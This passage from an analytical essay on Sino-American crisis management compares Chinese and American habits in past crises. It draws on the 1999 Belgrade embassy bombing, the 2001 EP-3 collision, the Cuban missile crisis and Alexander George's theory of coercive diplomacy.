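Zhang proposes combining crisis management with "opportunity management", by which he means making use of opportunities to cooperate. The phrase could easily be mistaken for more advice of this kind, but his meaning is close to the opposite. He argues that governments should work together wherever their interests overlap, stop reasoning from the worst case, and not let one dispute spoil cooperation on other matters. He specifically warns against being quick to suspend cooperation on major issues as a way of settling differences. Beijing did this in August 2022, when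 it suspended several defence dialogues after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

China's conduct is better evidence than this phrase. In January 1974 China fought the South Vietnamese navy near the Paracel Islands in the South China Sea. Zhang calls the operation a self-defence counterattack, but he notes that circumstances were favourable and that China recovered "in one stroke" islands that South Vietnam had occupied. The gain from the 1995–1996 Taiwan Strait crisis was political. By Zhang's account, Washington better understood afterwards how sensitive the Taiwan issue was, and Taiwan's drive for a larger diplomatic role weakened.

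The response to Pelosi's visit is a more recent example. The PLA held exercises and also increased its already frequent incursions across the median line of the Taiwan Strait, as Kamphausen and Rausch note. In both Taiwan crises, Beijing was responding to a visit it had opposed, and in both it tried to strengthen its position. Chinese leaders may have preferred that neither visit happen and still have wanted to make use of both once they happened.

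### Refusing to lose

Chinese leaders believe that foreign powers exploit trouble inside China, so in past crises, according to Swaine, they have gone to significant lengths to avoid appearing weak or giving in to pressure from a great power.

The 1962 border war with India shows how this belief can lead to the use of force. According to Zhang, Chinese leaders concluded that India was setting up military posts in disputed territory to change the border, exploiting China's difficulties. Swaine adds that they feared Soviet collusion with India and thought a weak response might encourage Washington to support an attack on the mainland from Taiwan. China attacked in October. In late November it announced a ceasefire and withdrew its troops to its own side of the line of actual control. The claim that India was encroaching is China's version of events, but the withdrawal is easier to explain if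 Beijing wanted to stop Indian advances than if it wanted more land.

Shuxian Luo of the University of Hawaii studied the 2012 standoff between China and the Philippines at Scarborough Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea. In her account in Kamphausen's volume, Chinese leaders weigh the risk of a domestic backlash if they hold back against the damage to China's foreign relations if they escalate. In 2012 the expected backlash was growing fast and the likely damage abroad looked small, so Beijing escalated. It was partly trying to avoid a loss at home and partly taking advantage of a favourable moment, and observers in Manila would have had trouble telling the two motives apart.

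Johnston reports that Chinese specialists also recognise that an external crisis may strengthen national cohesion and the leadership's legitimacy. But they describe this as a useful secondary effect, and focus more on the danger that public anger will spread and leave the government with fewer options.

### Does Beijing put winning first?

Santoro makes the strongest claim about Chinese priorities, arguing that China's main objective in a crisis is to advance its interests and "win", and that reducing the risk of escalation is at best secondary. He suggests this is because China is a rising power dissatisfied with the regional and global order. He also finds a deep-seated belief among Chinese strategists that they can control crises, and even wars, as long as nobody uses nuclear weapons. His evidence comes from PLA texts, articles by Chinese scholars and remarks by Chinese participants in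 unofficial dialogues.

Part of this is uncontroversial. Swaine's definition of successful crisis management also includes protecting or advancing one's core interests, and Santoro himself observes that the parties to a dangerous crisis often try both to avoid escalation and to prevail. His argument is distinctive in how he thinks Beijing ranks those two aims.

Texts that recommend both aims don't show that Beijing puts winning first. Santoro takes four ways to handle a crisis from the PLA's 2020 textbook. Two involve leading or influencing the crisis to China's benefit, and the other two are stopping it and setting it aside. The better test is what Chinese leaders do when they can't achieve both aims. Santoro cites research by Stein Tønnesson, who found that Beijing usually backs away when it sees a serious danger of a clash with the United States, an American ally or a country determined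 to resist. A government that always put winning first would back away less often.

Szanto's ten cases help to reconcile the two findings. He found that China generally preferred to escalate before de-escalating. He also found a strong "expressive" element in its behaviour, meaning conduct that does not follow from a rational calculation of advantage. Together, the studies suggest that Beijing often escalates at first and pulls back when the danger becomes obvious. If so, the main risk is that Chinese leaders will recognise the danger too late. Santoro's evidence about their confidence in controlling crises makes that a serious possibility.

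### Does Washington differ?

American leaders have also used crises. Swaine cites the political scientist Thomas Christensen, who argues that President Harry Truman needed greater public support for his grand strategy in the late 1940s. When war broke out in Korea, Truman tried to use it to strengthen a public crusade against communism. He had not started the war, and he sought a gain at home rather than territory or a concession from an opponent.

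Swaine regards this as normal behaviour for political leaders, but he sees two possible differences between the countries. American leaders may find it harder than Chinese leaders to manipulate a crisis, because the law, Congress and public opinion constrain them. He also finds little evidence that American decision-makers have deliberately created serious political-military crises to achieve their aims, whereas Beijing began the shelling in 1954 and 1958. The contrast between the two governments is therefore weak in how they use existing crises and stronger in whether they start them, though the clearest Chinese examples are nearly seventy years old.

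Many Chinese analysts would reject even that contrast, because they believe Washington has at times caused or manipulated crises to preserve its dominance or test the resolve of possible adversaries. Chinese officials share this suspicion. During the election scare of 2020, according to Santoro, Beijing asked Washington for assurance that President Donald Trump would not provoke a crisis over Taiwan to win a second term.

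## Why does Beijing settle blame and principle before it bargains?

Wu found that Chinese leaders usually begin by asking who caused the crisis. Those who suspect Washington of causing crises have a practical reason to ask. If they conclude that the other side is at fault, they expect it to make the first move to put things right. The leaders then agree on a few principles to guide their response and leave details such as wording, dates and payments to the diplomats.

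If an American diplomat calls early in a crisis to arrange the release of a detained crew, Chinese officials may therefore say only that the United States is responsible. The diplomat could easily take this as a refusal to negotiate, even though the officials may think the negotiation has just begun.

### The opening questions and the ground rules

In simulations, according to the Quincy Institute's manual, Chinese teams start with questions of this kind:

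- Who is to blame?
- Could the event plausibly have been an accident?
- Where and when did it happen? Chinese leaders are more suspicious of an incident near territory they claim, or close to a major political event such as a Communist Party meeting.
- Was the other side's response excessive, given what seemed to be at stake?
- Did it come close in time and place to a move by a third party, such as Japan?

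The teams use the answers to judge what the other side intends. The answers also affect who joins the decision-making and how China approaches the other government. According to the manual, Chinese leaders will not reply until they have agreed on the crisis's origins, its immediate trigger, the line to take and the situation they want afterwards. Slow institutions also delay replies, but the need for agreement would delay them even if information moved quickly.

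These questions are sensible, since an accident calls for a different response from an attack. But leaders have to answer them early, with poor information, and may then commit themselves in public to a wrong answer.

When Chinese players turn to principles, they may propose guidelines for their own diplomats and rules for both sides, namely the three ground rules against one-sided gains, surprise moves and lasting changes on the ground. Beijing has not always followed the rule against one-sided gains. In April 2001, President Jiang Zemin demanded an end to American surveillance flights while China was holding an American aircrew.

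Beijing has followed a similar order with other countries. In September 2010 Japan detained a Chinese fishing boat and its crew after a collision near islands that both countries claim. As Zhang Tuosheng recounts in *Research on China's Behavior in International Military Security Crises*, Beijing first protested urgently. When Japan continued to hold the captain, Beijing suspended all exchanges at vice-ministerial level and above. Tension eased after Japan released him on 24 September.

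### Where the firmness comes from

From 1840 to 1949, Western powers and Japan repeatedly forced concessions on China, a period Chinese people call the "Century of Humiliation". Swaine finds that the memory of this period has encouraged Chinese leaders to see the issue behind a crisis as a matter of right and wrong. In past crises they often believed they had to act because a stronger country would not heed their warnings or admit that its behaviour was unjust. To leaders who see a crisis this way, bargaining before the other side admits fault can look like submitting again.

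Leaders also worry about how they look at home. In May 1999 Jiang and his premier, Zhu Rongji, were vulnerable because both had argued for closer relations with Washington. Zhu had returned from the United States the month before without an agreement on China's entry to the World Trade Organization, and critics said he had offered too much. In Wu's view, this vulnerability made it hard for either man to argue for a mild response to the embassy bombing.

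Moral language also has tactical uses. According to the Quincy Institute's manual, claiming the moral high ground lets Chinese leaders take the initiative, win support at home and put the burden of calming the crisis on Washington. They may also be preparing a justification for using force later. American officials therefore cannot assume that talk of principle is only for show, or that it describes a fixed position.

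Beijing says it will not bargain over its "core interests". These include sovereignty, territory and the political system, but specialists do not agree on a list. According to Johnston, Wang Yong lists dignity, territory and national unity, and Yu Qiaohua, another specialist at the PLA National Defense University, adds long-term national development, the stability of political power and ethnic unity. Almost any serious dispute could touch one of Yu's six items. In practice, Beijing has been more flexible than the lists suggest. It said the crises of 1999 and 2001 both involved sovereignty and national dignity, but in both it settled for less than it had demanded.

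### "Just, advantageous, restrained"

Chinese specialists often cite the maxim "just, advantageous, restrained" (*youli, youli, youjie*) as their country's contribution to crisis management. The first two terms are different words in Chinese, though they look identical in the Latin alphabet. The maxim dates from the war against Japan, when the Chinese Communists were trying to cooperate with the Nationalists while also fighting them. As Johnston explains the terms, "just" means acting in self-defence, which rules out unprovoked attacks but preserves the right to retaliate. "Advantageous" means seeking victory with full preparation and without goals so ambitious that they cause needless losses. "Restrained" means stopping once the attack has been defeated, without pursuing the opponent to total defeat.

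The maxim can therefore both permit force and limit it. Leaders' judgment of blame matters a great deal because they may strike back once they decide that the other side started the fight. Even then, the operation should be small enough to win and should end early.

China's 1979 war with Vietnam, which Zhang calls a "self-defense counterattack", shows how loosely leaders can interpret the first term. China and Vietnam had a territorial dispute, but by Zhang's account Vietnam's Soviet-backed attack on Cambodia set off the war. Chinese leaders wanted to protect the region's security as well as their own and to oppose Soviet and Vietnamese expansion, which is a broad idea of self-defence. The operation had clearer limits. Chinese troops went in during February and withdrew completely in March after reaching their basic objectives, though China carried out smaller cross-border operations from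 1980.

A similar problem could arise with the United States. According to the Quincy Institute's manual, Chinese leaders have often used force only after what they saw as the other side's "first use" of it, but an opponent may define first use differently. Chinese leaders might count putting forces on high alert and moving them within striking range of China as first use. An American commander might order the same move as a precaution. If Chinese forces then opened fire, each government could believe that the other had started the fighting.

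Johnston is unsure how far the maxim constrains anyone. Leaders may use it to excuse conduct that breaks it, much as American leaders use the language of American exceptionalism, or they may use it to justify concessions at home once they have made enough demands to satisfy domestic opinion. The two confrontations with Washington in 1999 and 2001 offer some evidence for the second possibility.

### Belgrade, 1999

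Shortly before midnight on 7 May 1999, when it was already early morning on 8 May in Beijing, American aircraft dropped five bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. The bombs killed three Chinese journalists. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing* reports 21 wounded, while *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh 2000), a report for the US Congress, gives 27. The table combines these two accounts with Wu's and uses each country's local dates.

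| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | The ambassador, James Sasser, apologises. President Bill Clinton expresses regret but defends the air campaign. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright delivers a letter of apology. | Leaders meet, believing the attack was deliberate, and decide on conditions for Washington. Large protests begin. |
| 9 May | Clinton sends Jiang a written apology and tries to telephone him. | Officials decline the call. Leaders decide to suspend or postpone several dialogues. Vice President Hu Jintao appeals for calm on television. |
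| 10 May | Clinton apologises in public. | The foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, presents four demands. |
| 11 May | | State media begin to report the American apologies. |
| 12–13 May | American missions in China lower their flags. Clinton signs a book of condolence. | The protests end. |
| 14 May | Clinton promises a full investigation and an envoy to report on it. | Jiang takes Clinton's call. |

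Tang's four demands were an open and official apology, a thorough investigation, prompt publication of the results, and severe punishment for those responsible.

American officials apologized quickly, but the word alone did not satisfy Beijing. Wu explains that an apology in Chinese implies a willingness to take responsibility, and Chinese leaders heard sympathy along with arguments that someone else was to blame. Albright offered her "sincere apologies and condolences" on the first day, in the letter printed in *Albright Apologizes for Accidental Bombing of China Embassy* (1999). According to Wu, she also used the letter to defend the air campaign and accuse China of siding with Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president. Clinton's first remarks were informal answers to reporters. At the UN Security Council that day, the American representative, Peter Burleigh, said he was deeply sorry *if*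 NATO was responsible and blamed Milosevic alone for the wider crisis, according to the United Nations' *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest over Attack* (1999).

The order of events supports Wu's view that Beijing would not respond to American overtures until Washington had begun to meet its demands. Clinton had apologised publicly before Jiang took the call, and he promised an investigation during it. The end of the protests probably also helped by making the conversation less risky for Jiang at home.

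Beijing demanded an investigation and received a detailed account of American errors. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999) contains the explanation that Pickering delivered in Beijing that June as Clinton's envoy. An intelligence officer had a street address for the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency and tried to locate it by comparing house numbers on parallel streets. This method is unsuitable for aiming bombs, and the officer picked a building about 300 metres from the right one. The databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the Chinese embassy at an address it had left in 1996, and later reviews caught neither error. Another intelligence officer suspected that it was the wrong building, but missed phone calls and a lack of follow-up kept those doubts from reaching senior commanders.

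This did not persuade Beijing. Pickering had also acknowledged that many American officials knew where the embassy was and that its address was in the phone book. Chinese officials thought the United States must have known the location, and Tang called for a "satisfactory explanation", as CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing* reported.

The two governments still agreed on money. On 30 July Washington agreed to pay $4.5 million to the families of the dead and the injured. American officials called these "humanitarian payments" to avoid setting a precedent for other claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Pay $4.5 Million for Bombing of Chinese Embassy in Yugoslavia*. The Chinese Foreign Ministry calls the payments compensation. In December Washington agreed to seek $28 million from Congress for the embassy building, and Beijing agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage protesters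 had done to American missions. The following April, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. Dumbaugh reports that Beijing again rejected the American explanation and repeated its demand for punishment.

Beijing therefore got a public apology, a published investigation, a large payment and some disciplinary action. But the presidents did not speak for six days, while protesters trapped Sasser in the embassy and burned the American consul-general's residence in Chengdu. The protests gave Washington a grievance too. In Senate testimony summarised in *May 27 Roth on China Embassy Bombing in Belgrade*, Assistant Secretary of State Stanley Roth called the bombing a "tragic mistake" but said it did not excuse China's failure to protect American diplomats.

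Wu thinks Chinese leaders may have decided too soon that the attack was deliberate, and should have waited for more evidence. Their haste may also have made the fourth demand, for severe punishment, impossible to satisfy. A government would demand such punishment for a plot, but it is much harder to apply to mistakes spread across several agencies, and Beijing was bound to see anything milder as a cover-up.

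### The EP-3 collision, 2001

The EP-3 and the Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea on 1 April 2001. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, was lost. The damaged EP-3 landed without permission at a military base on Hainan island, where China detained the crew of 24.

Each government already had grounds to blame the other. The United States had increased its flights in the second half of 2000 and was sending planes four or five times a week to within about fifty miles of the Chinese coast. PLA officers had complained in May 2000 that the planes came too close. Chinese pilots began intercepting them more aggressively that December, and Washington protested twice before the collision.

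This time, by Wu's account, Chinese leaders concluded from the first reports that the collision was an accident and that they should settle it as soon as possible. They still held the United States responsible. On the first evening Zhou Wenzhong, an assistant foreign minister, told the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, that the EP-3 had caused the collision by turning suddenly. Prueher disputed this, and American officials blamed the Chinese pilot. Zhou said that the crew were safe but refused Prueher's request to see them.

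On 2 April Zhou demanded an apology and said American diplomats could visit the crew the next evening. President George W. Bush publicly complained about the delay that day. On 3 April Jiang responded with the broadest Chinese demands of the crisis. He wanted the United States to accept full responsibility, apologise to the Chinese people and immediately stop all surveillance flights near China's coast.

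In private, Chinese leaders then adopted a more flexible plan. They would struggle resolutely for sovereignty and dignity, but also follow the maxim of being just, advantageous and restrained and seek an early settlement to keep relations stable. The maxim seems to have limited how far they took the struggle in this case. They divided the dispute into three steps. The crew could leave once Washington apologised, the two sides would then settle the return of the aircraft, and after that China would demand an end to the flights and payment for its losses. The crew would therefore not have to wait for an agreement on surveillance, which was much harder to reach.

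On 4 April Tang told Prueher that China would let the crew go if the United States apologised. Secretary of State Colin Powell expressed regret over the pilot that day, and Bush did the same on 5 April, the day Prueher and Zhou worked out a five-step plan. Darryl Johnson, a senior State Department official at the time, recalls in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), an American oral history, that American officials had found it hard even to identify someone in Beijing to negotiate with. Between 6 and 9 April the two sides bargained over wording, and the American draft went from "regret" to "sorry" to "very sorry".

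On 11 April, Prueher (2001) wrote in *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang* that the United States was "very sorry" for the loss suffered by the Chinese people and the pilot's family. He was also "very sorry" that the plane had entered Chinese airspace and landed without verbal clearance. He did not accept responsibility for the collision and wrote that the full picture was still unclear.

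Each government then published its own Chinese translation. The American embassy used *feichang baoqian* for "very sorry". Chinese state media used *shenbiao qianyi*, which means "to express a profound apology" but can suggest reservations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Very Sorry' Proves to Be Key Phrase*. Jiang had asked for *daoqian*, the plain word for "apologise". All three expressions contain the character *qian*, which implies that the speaker is at fault, and a language expert told the newspaper that there would probably have been no way out without it. Officials in Washington could say that they had expressed sympathy and admitted only to a landing without clearance, while officials in Beijing could say that the Americans had apologised. The crew left China on 12 April.

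By demanding that the United States accept responsibility, Beijing had obtained public expressions of regret from Bush and Powell, two uses of "very sorry", and a meeting on 18 April to discuss the causes of the collision. Prueher acknowledged that China intended to bring up the surveillance flights at that meeting, but did not promise to stop them. Wu notes that Chinese negotiators stopped pressing their account of the collision once bargaining began, which makes him wonder how accurate the PLA's information had been.

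China held the crew for eleven days, which made Americans increasingly angry. Some members of Congress called the crew hostages, and some wanted to oppose Beijing's bid for the 2008 Olympics or refuse to renew normal trade relations. Wu argues that China should have released the crew early and kept only the aircraft until the two sides had a deal. An early release would probably have calmed American opinion, but with the crew home, Washington might never have agreed to say "very sorry".

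Both cases fit the sequence of blame, then principles, then particulars, but they are weak evidence that the sequence is distinctively Chinese. In both, American actions had led to Chinese deaths, or Beijing believed they had, and most governments would ask who was responsible. American officials also rejected blame and pressed their own demands. A better test would be a crisis that began with an obvious Chinese mistake.

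### Does moral language make compromise harder?

On 3 April 2001 Jiang took the kind of public stand on principle that the joint rules later warned against, but within eight days his government accepted much less than he had demanded. One explanation, based on Johnston's suggestion about the maxim, is that leaders who have already defended the country's dignity in public are harder to accuse of weakness when they settle.

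In his speech on 9 May 1999, Hu Jintao similarly expressed the government's support for lawful protests and praised the protesters' patriotism, then asked them to stay calm and obey the law. By Wu's account, Hu had to express approval before he could call for restraint. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, then urged readers to turn their anger into work and study that would make China stronger. In 2001 the government used much the same message but also forbade students to demonstrate.

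This way out works only if the other side offers something Chinese leaders can present as an admission of fault. Even then, it may not satisfy everyone. After the 2001 letter, a company manager told the *People's Daily* website that American leaders should pay compensation and apologise at a globally televised news conference, the Los Angeles Times reported. American officials may also mistake an opening demand for Beijing's final position and give up on talks or respond with more pressure.

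The 2001 settlement was relatively easy to present in two ways because it consisted mostly of words. If Chinese leaders had to make a visible concession over territory or Taiwan, a convenient translation would protect them much less at home.

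## What do American officials expect, and do they act on it?

American officials usually want to talk to the other government before settling who is to blame. They tend to see a crisis as an unwelcome interruption that the two sides can end by quickly making contact and working out a deal. They learned much of this from dealing with the Soviet Union, and Washington has since asked Beijing for arrangements like those it had with Moscow. But American leaders have also relied on threats. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which did the most to shape their thinking, the United States imposed a naval blockade as well as negotiating.

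### The Soviet model

In October 1962 American leaders learned that the Soviet Union was secretly deploying nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a blockade. After several days the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles in exchange for an American promise not to invade the island. According to the treaty history on the Federation of American Scientists' page *Hotline*, the crisis showed how badly leaders needed prompt, direct contact.

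In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a "hotline" that would operate around the clock. Lincoln Parish Journal's *This Day in History* (2024) quotes Kennedy as saying that the times required "quick, dependable communication in time of emergency". Such a line is meant to reduce the danger of an accident, a miscalculation or a surprise attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, Washington used the hotline to keep Moscow from misunderstanding American fleet movements in the Mediterranean, according to the commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021). Washington still moved its ships, but the hotline made doing so less dangerous.

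The two navies also needed rules because the Soviet fleet had grown rapidly since the mid-1960s and its ships and aircraft often operated close to American ones. Washington proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970, according to FAS. In May 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which prohibits simulated attacks on the other side's ships and aircraft, aerobatics over ships, and dropping hazardous objects near them. Under the procedures FAS describes, each side normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés pass on information about incidents, and officials meet every year to review the agreement.

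The agreement outlasted the Soviet Union. American and Russian officers celebrated its fortieth anniversary in 2012, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022), and the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) shows that they were still holding the annual meeting in 2021. Neither the hotline nor the naval rules required Washington and Moscow to agree on who had caused their rivalry. American officials with this experience could easily expect Beijing to accept similar arrangements on the same terms, but Chinese officials want to discuss causes first.

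### Alexander George and controlled pressure

American scholars turned this experience into a theory of crisis bargaining. *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (George, Hall and Simons, 1971) begins with an American failure with China. By early November 1950, Chinese troops had fought American and South Korean forces in North Korea and then broken off contact. The National Security Council, which advises the president, saw that the United States could no longer unify Korea by force without a larger war, and recommended negotiations. But President Truman had left the American commander, General Douglas MacArthur, free to continue as long as he saw a reasonable chance of success. MacArthur resumed his advance towards the Chinese border, and on 25 November the Chinese launched an all-out offensive.

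Alexander George suggests that the Chinese may have paused deliberately, to let Washington absorb the warning and reconsider its aims, though he acknowledges that they may simply have been following guerrilla practice. Either way, MacArthur's advance contradicted the diplomacy that Washington was trying to begin.

From the deliberations over Cuba, George drew seven requirements for using force in a crisis:

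- The president must control each military step.
- Operations must include pauses, so that the opponent has time to read a signal and answer it.
- Each move must show resolve and match the stated demand, without hinting at larger aims or at a readiness to settle for much less.
- Military moves must fit the diplomacy.
- They must work, and do little damage to anything except their target.
- They must not leave the opponent with an urgent need to escalate.
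- They must not look like the start of a large war.

These requirements are about applying pressure without losing control of it. George called the wider strategy "coercive diplomacy". *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy* (Levy, 2008) describes it as combining threats, and limited force if necessary, with inducements. The government tries to persuade an opponent to stop or undo something, or else to get the best compromise available.

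The pressure can vary. An ultimatum contains a demand, a deadline and a credible threat of punishment. In what George called the "try-and-see" approach, a government makes a demand without an explicit threat or deadline and watches what happens. It can also threaten to raise the pressure gradually. George thought coercive diplomacy was most likely to succeed when the coercing side cared more about the issue than its opponent did, and when the opponent felt short of time and feared escalation.

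Kennedy blockaded Cuba to get the Soviet missiles out without attacking them. George notes in his study of the crisis that an air strike or invasion would have caused heavy casualties and risked war. But nobody in Washington expected Khrushchev to withdraw the missiles without pressure. In George's interpretation, Kennedy was willing to be conciliatory but believed he had to establish his credibility with threats first. According to Levy, documents released later confirmed that Kennedy was prepared to make substantial concessions. Over Laos in 1961–1962, he had instead signalled early that he would compromise and added occasional military threats afterwards.

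Kennedy's conduct over Cuba therefore resembles what specialists often describe as Chinese practice, in which leaders stand firm at first and become flexible later. Some American officials remembered only the firmness. They concluded that success in a crisis was largely a matter of "national guts", and that opponents would back down before superior American power. Kennedy had kept secret his promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, which made this mistake easy to make. George and colleagues think this misreading may have contributed to President Johnson's decision to bomb North Vietnam in 1965. George also suspected that confidence in crisis management had made intervention more tempting, because leaders thought they could stop a small war from growing.

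### What American leaders expect of a crisis

American leaders have often seen crises as exceptional events that circumstances or aggressive powers force on them, according to Swaine. They usually believe that a crisis calls for negotiation and, in many cases, compromise, and that it should ideally end with an explicit understanding of each side's rights and responsibilities. They see themselves as cautious and as acting within international law.

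If a crisis is an interruption, its history matters less than ending it. This may be why the American participants in simulations concentrated on the immediate problem and tended to treat it separately from its history. This approach can help because two governments can sometimes agree on how to return a crew or separate their ships even when they would never agree on who was at fault. But it works less well when one side believes the situation before the incident was itself unjust.

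American leaders also tend to prefer direct, timely contact and clear, decisive signals. Swaine attributes this partly to a belief that clarity helps in a crisis and partly to confidence in American military superiority. But President Eisenhower was deliberately ambiguous over the Taiwan Strait in the 1950s, and Chinese participants at the 2004 conference in Beijing thought American signals were even vaguer and less consistent than their own government's. They pointed out that Washington says it has no preference about Taiwan's future as long as the outcome is peaceful, yet sells arms to the island.

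### Where these habits misfire with Beijing

American crisis managers tend to think that an early conversation between the two presidents can quickly solve the problem. In the Quincy Institute's manual, Swaine warns that if the presidents talk before Chinese leaders have decided what happened and how to respond, China's president may feel obliged to take a rigid, accusatory position to protect his standing as a nationalist. He may then find it hard to retreat.

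After the embassy bombing in 1999, Chinese officials delayed a conversation between Clinton and Jiang, partly because they feared it would end in an impasse, according to the Chinese scholar Wu Baiyi, whom Swaine cites. The Americans mistook the delay for hostility, but it may have made a later agreement easier.

American leaders may also dismiss early Chinese warnings, and even deadlines, as "cheap talk" if they see no military movements to match. In 1950 they also had reason to doubt Beijing's warning about Korea because it came through the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, whom Secretary of State Dean Acheson did not consider credible. But Swaine explains that Chinese leaders apparently avoided open military signals so that they could concentrate their forces and keep surprise on their side if the warning failed. An official who waits for troop movements before taking a warning seriously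 may therefore respond too late.

Americans may also overlook the political dates that make Chinese leaders more suspicious. Those who know little Chinese history may miss a comparison with past humiliations that seems obvious in Beijing.

A related weakness is that American officials neglect Beijing's distinction between "white hulls" (coast guard and maritime militia vessels) and "grey hulls" (warships). Judging a ship by what it does is reasonable, because a collision with a coast guard ship can also kill people. But the United States has white hulls too, and has sent Coast Guard cutters to the South China Sea, so it could sometimes respond without a warship.

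The Quincy Institute's manual also lists groupthink among American weaknesses. Its examples include the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, Vietnam, the Iraq war and the Cuban missile crisis. The last is surprising, because Americans often treat it as a model of crisis management.

### The record of coercion

According to Swaine, the United States has used or threatened force in political-military crises more often than any other power, including China, since the Second World War. This partly reflects how many allies and interests it has around the world, and it does not show who started the crises. But it suggests that Washington does not rely mainly on procedures for de-escalation.

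American leaders have usually fought much weaker states, but they have threatened strong and weak ones alike. They have also made nuclear threats against countries that had no nuclear weapons, including China, which did not test one until 1964. In January 1954 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced a policy of "massive retaliation", which seemed to mean that even a local attack could bring a nuclear strike on the aggressor's homeland. Eisenhower and Dulles then threatened China with tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–1955. In September 1958 Dulles again threatened a high level of force, perhaps including nuclear weapons.

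Eisenhower acted more cautiously than these threats suggest. He resisted giving the military independent control over decisions to use tactical nuclear weapons, and intelligence reports apparently persuaded him to stop publicly comparing them to conventional weapons. Swaine, in *Sino-American Crisis Management and the U.S.-Japan Alliance*, considers it highly unlikely that Eisenhower was prepared to use them to resolve either crisis. The threats were still coercive, and Chinese leaders could not know whether he was bluffing.

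American leaders trust threats largely because they believe they have "escalation dominance", meaning that they could prevail at each higher level of fighting, so an opponent would have little reason to escalate. Many have also believed that unwanted wars begin when a government fails to show resolve early enough. These leaders see a sudden show of force, such as the dispatch of two carrier groups in 1996, as a way to prevent war.

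American specialists disagree about how to deter Beijing. Some prefer bluffs and even nuclear threats, because they fear civilian leaders could lose control of conventional forces sent as a signal. Others would avoid bluffs and rely on conventional forces. The analyst Abram Shulsky argues that only dramatic escalation will deter Beijing, because Chinese leaders see smaller military moves as normal tools of crisis management. Chinese scholars reject his argument completely and say their government has become more restrained.

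Americans can also make a crisis a matter of principle. Swaine suggests that the closest American equivalent to China's attachment to sovereignty is concern for the credibility of American promises, especially to allies. A president who believes that a concession over one island would make every ally doubt those promises will find it very difficult to divide the dispute into smaller parts. American leaders have also described crises as struggles for freedom against communism, terrorism or "rogue states". This language sometimes made American conduct riskier, but it did not usually prevent an eventual compromise with China.

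American leaders have generally been much more careful about fighting strong opponents. Since the Korean War, they have placed great importance on avoiding a direct war with China. Early in 1965, however, they apparently paid too little attention to the rules for American aircraft flying near North Vietnam, and an unintended clash with Chinese fighters followed over Hainan. Washington then put more emphasis on its ban on pursuing aircraft into Chinese airspace. The rules helped limit the war, but American officials took them seriously only after the clash.

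Habitually making large threats and then using force cautiously is risky. Swaine warns that a gap between American words and actions could strengthen the belief, held by some in China, that China could deter the United States fairly easily in a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese leaders might then treat an American warning as a bluff, as American leaders treated China's warning in 1950.

### Does Washington manage crises in order to win them?

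Xia Liping argues that in crises the United States tries to extract concessions from weaker states, while with nuclear powers it seeks a settlement on American terms at tolerable risk. The American record supports Xia's distinction between weak and strong opponents. Xia's account of American aims is also close to George's theory, in which a government tries to secure compliance or the best compromise it can get while avoiding unwanted escalation.

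But George also advised leaders to demand only what was essential and to offer something in return. Kennedy did both in 1962, and in 2001 the United States expressed regret, in carefully chosen words, to get the EP-3's crew home. In both cases, American leaders wanted a favourable result but did not insist that only the other side make concessions.

Outcomes alone don't show whether Xia is right, because people often disagree about who won a crisis. *Essence of Victory*, an article on the Cuban missile crisis, finds that people use few objective criteria to decide. Their existing beliefs and the way governments present the result can matter more than the terms of the settlement.

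George defined coercive diplomacy as a defensive response to an opponent's attempt to change the status quo. Levy objects that the two sides will often disagree about which of them is on the defensive. He draws on prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. People judge losses against a "reference point", which may differ from the present situation. A state that has lost territory, for instance, may still regard it as its own and see any attempt to stop it from retaking the territory as a further loss.

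If this holds for Taiwan, an American threat meant only to preserve the status quo could look to Chinese leaders like an attempt to take something from them, and they might then accept more risk than Washington expected. American officials could sincerely believe they were acting defensively while Chinese officials concluded, as Xia does, that the Americans were trying to win.

### Doctrine, requests and conduct

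Washington asks other governments for de-escalation procedures. Amanda Hsiao observes, in the collection by Hsiao and colleagues, that since the 1990s American officials have taken the approach with China that they took with the Soviet Union, pressing for hotlines, maritime rules and defence dialogues. In January 1998 the two countries signed an agreement to hold regular consultations on safety at sea. But Washington has also refused rules it did not want, much as Beijing is reluctant to accept rules that might constrain it. The 1972 agreement with Moscow contained no rules for encounters between submarines because the United States insisted on leaving them out, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

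The phrase describes only half of American doctrine, since the pauses, clear signals and presidential control that George called for were ways to make coercion safer. It describes American conduct least well, because American conduct has depended heavily on the opponent's strength. China now has nuclear weapons and powerful conventional forces, so past behaviour suggests that Washington would be reluctant to fight it. An American president might still open a crisis by moving ships towards China and asking to speak to Xi Jinping. According to the Quincy Institute's manual, Chinese leaders tend to find American military movements more credible than diplomatic messages, so they would probably pay more attention to the ships than to the request.

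## When does each side count escalation as crisis management?

An American president who sends ships towards China while asking to speak to Xi is escalating, though many American officials would still call this crisis management. Chinese military writers make similar arguments for their own side, and they also cite the eight joint principles. But the PLA trains mainly to fight wars, and Johnston finds that several of its ideas about using force are inconsistent with those principles. Few Chinese experts discuss the inconsistency in detail.

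### Momentum and war control

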